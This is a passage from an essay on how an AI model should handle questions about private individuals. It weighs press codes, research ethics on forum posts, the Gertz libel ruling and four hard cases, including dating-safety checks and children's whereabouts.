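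Hardly anyone has told an AI company what it may say about them, so the view in the last column, that the person should decide, needs a default for everyone else. The table uses "answer" for Vale's job and "decline" for her address. That difference comes from ordinary expectations about workplaces and homes, not from the principle that she should decide, so people who hold this view have to take their defaults from the second view.

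To decline request 4, the assistant also has to decline the same question about every other private individual, including those about whom it has found nothing. Suppose the manager asks about each of his nurses in turn. If the assistant replies that it found nothing about ten of them and declines to discuss the eleventh, he can infer that it found something about that nurse.

Filtering and differential privacy change only what a model can recall, so a developer who adopts either method must still choose which column of the table the assistant should follow. Without web search, an assistant trained in either way might fail at request 1, which every view allows it to answer, or invent an employer. With web search, it would answer as it would have without either method. Requests 3 and 4 depend on comparing two live pages, and in request 6 the user points to the thread, so neither method makes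 much difference to them.

### How reporters and researchers treat people who did not seek attention

*Code of Ethics* (2014), a voluntary code from the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) in the United States, says that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than those "who seek power, influence or attention". It also warns that "legal access to information differs from an ethical justification to publish". That warning contradicts the first view, and it comes from a profession with an interest in publishing. The society's members approved a revised code in October 2026. It keeps the four main principles, including minimising harm, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

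British newspapers that belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator, are contractually bound to follow a more detailed code. The version published by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) entitles everyone to respect for their private life and health. When someone complains, IPSO considers what that person had already disclosed and how public the material already was. *The Editors' Codebook* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026) lists questions IPSO suggests about social media posts, such as who posted the material, how many people could see it, and whether the poster would have expected it to spread further.

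One of the Codebook's cases resembles Vale's. A man wrote on Facebook about a spider bite and his medical treatment, and Mirror.co.uk used the post and a photograph of his blistered arm. He complained that he had written for friends and family. IPSO agreed that he was entitled to consider such pictures private but rejected the complaint because he had published a similar picture himself, in a way that led many people to share it. His post had opened by asking people to read it and "bring awareness". Vale also described her treatment in public, but she made no such appeal and left out her name. The ruling therefore supports repeating what borrowed_bean wrote more than identifying her.

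Researchers who study forums disagree about how public a post is. Sugiura's *Researching Online Forums* compares reading public forum posts to reading letters in a newspaper or overhearing a conversation on a bus. These comparisons lead to different conclusions, because someone who writes to a newspaper wants readers, while passengers on a bus merely accept that others may overhear them. The University of Twente's *Social media research* quotes the view of Norway's research ethics committee for the social sciences that "not all info openly available online is public".

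A common compromise is to use what people wrote but disguise who wrote it. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tested how well this worked in 22 studies of Reddit. He searched for phrases from each study to try to find the original posts. Three studies had quoted users word for word, and he found 38 of their 41 sources. The other 19 claimed to have reworded the posts, but he still found sources from 11 of those studies. In one, the researchers had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase. He found no sources from a study whose researchers had tested their own rewording, or from three that each drew on at least a dozen forums. Reagle searched by hand and seldom looked past the first 20 results, so an AI agent might find more.

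His results apply to request 6. If the summary quotes borrowed_bean's sentence about going back to night shifts, anyone who receives the summary can search for the sentence and find her account. The assistant could instead combine several patients' experiences in its own words. If it has a search tool, it could also search for its own sentences before answering, much as the most careful researchers did.

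### Public figures for a limited range of issues

American libel law goes further than the press codes in defining who counts as private. In 1968 a Chicago policeman shot and killed a youth, whose family hired a lawyer, Elmer Gertz, to sue the policeman. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely called Gertz a "Leninist", implied that he had a criminal record and accused him of helping to frame the policeman. The magazine's managing editor checked none of this, but added an introduction vouching for the writer's research.

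Public figures can win a libel case only by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) that private individuals don't have to prove this, though states must still require some fault. The Court reasoned that private people have less access to the media, and so less chance to correct a falsehood, and that they haven't invited public attention as people who seek office or prominence have.

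The majority added that most public figures are public only "for a limited range of issues", usually because they have joined a particular controversy. Lawyers now call them limited-purpose public figures. Gertz had written books and led civic groups, and the appeals court had doubted that he was a private person. The Supreme Court looked instead at his small part in this controversy and ruled that he was not a public figure.

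*Gertz* concerns false statements, so it would give Vale no claim against someone who revealed her transplant. But a developer can still ask, as *Gertz* does, whether a person is a public figure on the issue at hand. If Vale led a campaign to stop her clinic from closing, an assistant could repeat what she said about the closure at a public meeting, but her transplant would stay private unless she made it part of the campaign.

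The justices also wanted a general rule because, they said, weighing the interests afresh in every case would make results unpredictable and give the courts an unmanageable task. A company whose assistant answers questions about millions of people has even more reason to want general rules, although such rules will sometimes give the wrong result.

### What an assistant can't borrow

The press codes are designed for people who can make enquiries. A reporter can telephone Vale, hear her side and ask an editor whether the story justifies the intrusion. British editors who cite the public interest must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve it and be proportionate, and explain how they reached that decision at the time. An assistant replies within seconds, usually without a person reviewing the answer. The law firm Wiggin quotes IPSO's position that "people not technology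 should make the final decisions".

An assistant can therefore follow the codes' ordinary rules more safely than their exceptions. It can withhold a private person's medical history without interviewing anybody, but it can't establish that exposing it would serve the public. If a newspaper's editors considered that question before publishing, the assistant can report what the newspaper published and name it as the source.

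The press's practice of publishing corrections is harder to apply to a language model. After the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, the *Daily Star* printed a picture of a girl who had not been involved, with a caption suggesting that she was missing. An agency had supplied the claim, which came from a hoax Twitter account, but IPSO still held the newspaper responsible. The next day's front page pointed readers to an apology, illustrated with her photograph. If an assistant wrongly tells one user that a colleague of Vale's is borrowed_bean, the company behind it has no later edition in which to correct the mistake for that user, and may never learn of it. Preventing errors therefore matters more for an assistant than for a newspaper.

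### Four hard cases

A woman is about to meet a man from a dating site and asks an assistant whether he has a conviction for violence. On the first view, it should tell her anything lawful it finds. The press codes mostly support answering too, since courts normally sit in public and the Editors' Code counts exposing crime and protecting public safety as public interests. If the person concerned decides, the man would probably object, though he might have a good case only if the conviction were old and minor.

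The main danger is confusing the man with someone who shares his name. The assistant should report a conviction only if it can cite a court record or news report, and should point out which details, such as age and town, match the man she describes. It should also explain that finding nothing doesn't show he is safe, because the search may have missed a case or he may never have been charged. Since the assistant can't confirm that a date is planned, it should give the same answer it would give anyone who asked, and leave out his address. Under the Editors' Code, it would generally leave out his relatives too, because newspapers shouldn't identify them without consent unless they are relevant to the story.

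The second case is somebody who went viral once. The Codebook describes a customer at a drive-through restaurant who thought he had seen a giant rat and filmed the worker serving him. The video appeared on Facebook and then on the *Daily Mirror*'s website. IPSO rejected the worker's complaint because she was doing a public-facing job in plain view and the video revealed nothing private about her. But she had done nothing to attract attention, and in *Gertz* the justices thought that involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare".

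An assistant can respect both decisions by distinguishing questions about the event from questions about the person. If someone asks about the rat video, it can describe the video without naming her. If someone gives her name years later and asks what she does now, the video doesn't justify answering. A request for her name is harder, because a newspaper may have printed it. On the first view, the assistant can give the name if a newspaper did. On the other two, it should usually leave the name out, since people can understand the story without it.

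The third case is a request about a child. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a ten-year-old girl won a swimming race and names her club, and a user asks where and when she trains. Each fact might be on a public page, so on the first view the assistant could compile a timetable of her movements. Under the Editors' Code, only an "exceptional public interest" can override the interests of children under 16, and a parent's fame alone can't justify publishing details of a child's private life. Wiggin also reports that IPSO encourages journalists to consider asking for consent again before reusing a child's picture in a different context. Using a race report to build a timetable similarly moves information about a child into a different context.

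The view that the person concerned should decide gives less guidance about children, because a ten-year-old usually can't decide alone. Her parents could decide for her, but an assistant can't confirm that a user is a parent, or that a parent who asks is allowed to see her. The assistant should therefore decline to give any child's whereabouts to anyone, but it should still say who won a race. It may not always know that someone is a child, since many pages give no age, and a ten-year-old described on an old page may now be an adult. Declining to give any private person's whereabouts avoids most of this problem.

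In the last case, a user claims to be the subject and writes, "I'm Dorrit Vale. Can people tell that I'm borrowed_bean?" If Vale is asking, she has an excellent reason, and on the view that she should decide, nobody has a better claim to the answer. If her manager is asking, a truthful answer tells him what he wants to know. UKRI's *Internet-mediated research*, guidance from a British research funder, lists establishing someone's "real" identity among the ethical problems of studying people online. Researchers can arrange an interview, but an assistant usually has only the user's word. A login identifies the account, but it doesn't prove that its owner is the nurse in Lower Tansy.

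The assistant could still help without confirming the link. It could explain that a job, a small town and the date of an operation can together identify a writer, and suggest that anyone worried about an old account remove such details. For anything more, it could direct the user to a process where the company checks identities. This would be slower for Vale, but it wouldn't give her manager an easy way to get around the rule.

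### Five factors for a norm

These cases suggest five factors a developer could consider when deciding what an assistant may disclose about a person. Each would sometimes lead to the wrong answer.

The most familiar view goes by the subject's role, and journalists, judges and OpenAI all use some version of it. Justice Brennan's dissent in *Gertz* contains the best argument against it. He thought the public is mainly interested in an event and what the people involved did, and that the event matters no less when one of them is a private individual. If a driver who has never held office or sought attention causes a fatal crash, people may need to know what she did, and a rule based only on roles would protect her too much.

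Developers can also sort information by type and treat health, home addresses and similar details as sensitive. Type is the easiest factor to put into a rule, but the same type of information can be harmless or dangerous depending on whom it concerns. An assistant that relied on type alone would refuse to discuss the illness of the man with the spider bite, even though he asked people to read about it. It would also reveal where a nurse in hiding works, which she needs to keep private.

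Requiring a citable source makes it harder for a model to present an invention as fact, and lets the user check the answer. But a citation shows only that a statement has a source. A people-search site can be an accurate, citable source for Vale's home address, and a link to it would make the answer more useful to a stalker. Links can also expose a post that the assistant has tried to disguise. If it carefully rewords borrowed_bean's post and then links to it, a reader can find the original without Reagle's search.

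A rule against linking information from different settings would cover requests 3 and 4, where no single page contains the answer. But an assistant often has to link pages to avoid accusing the wrong person. In the dating case, it has to compare the age and town in a court report with those on the man's profile, or it may tell the woman about somebody else's conviction. Reporters also uncover wrongdoing by connecting records that nobody had compared. A developer would have to decide what each link is for, then prohibit some and require others.

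The last factor is the harm a wrong answer can do. In a footnote to *Gertz*, the majority observed that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie", and an assistant is badly placed to issue corrections. This is a good reason to be cautious when answering questions about someone's convictions or who owns a pseudonym. But in Vale's case, the correct answer does the harm. If developers based their rules mainly on the harm from errors, they would relax them as models became more accurate, and her manager would be more likely to find out about her kidney.
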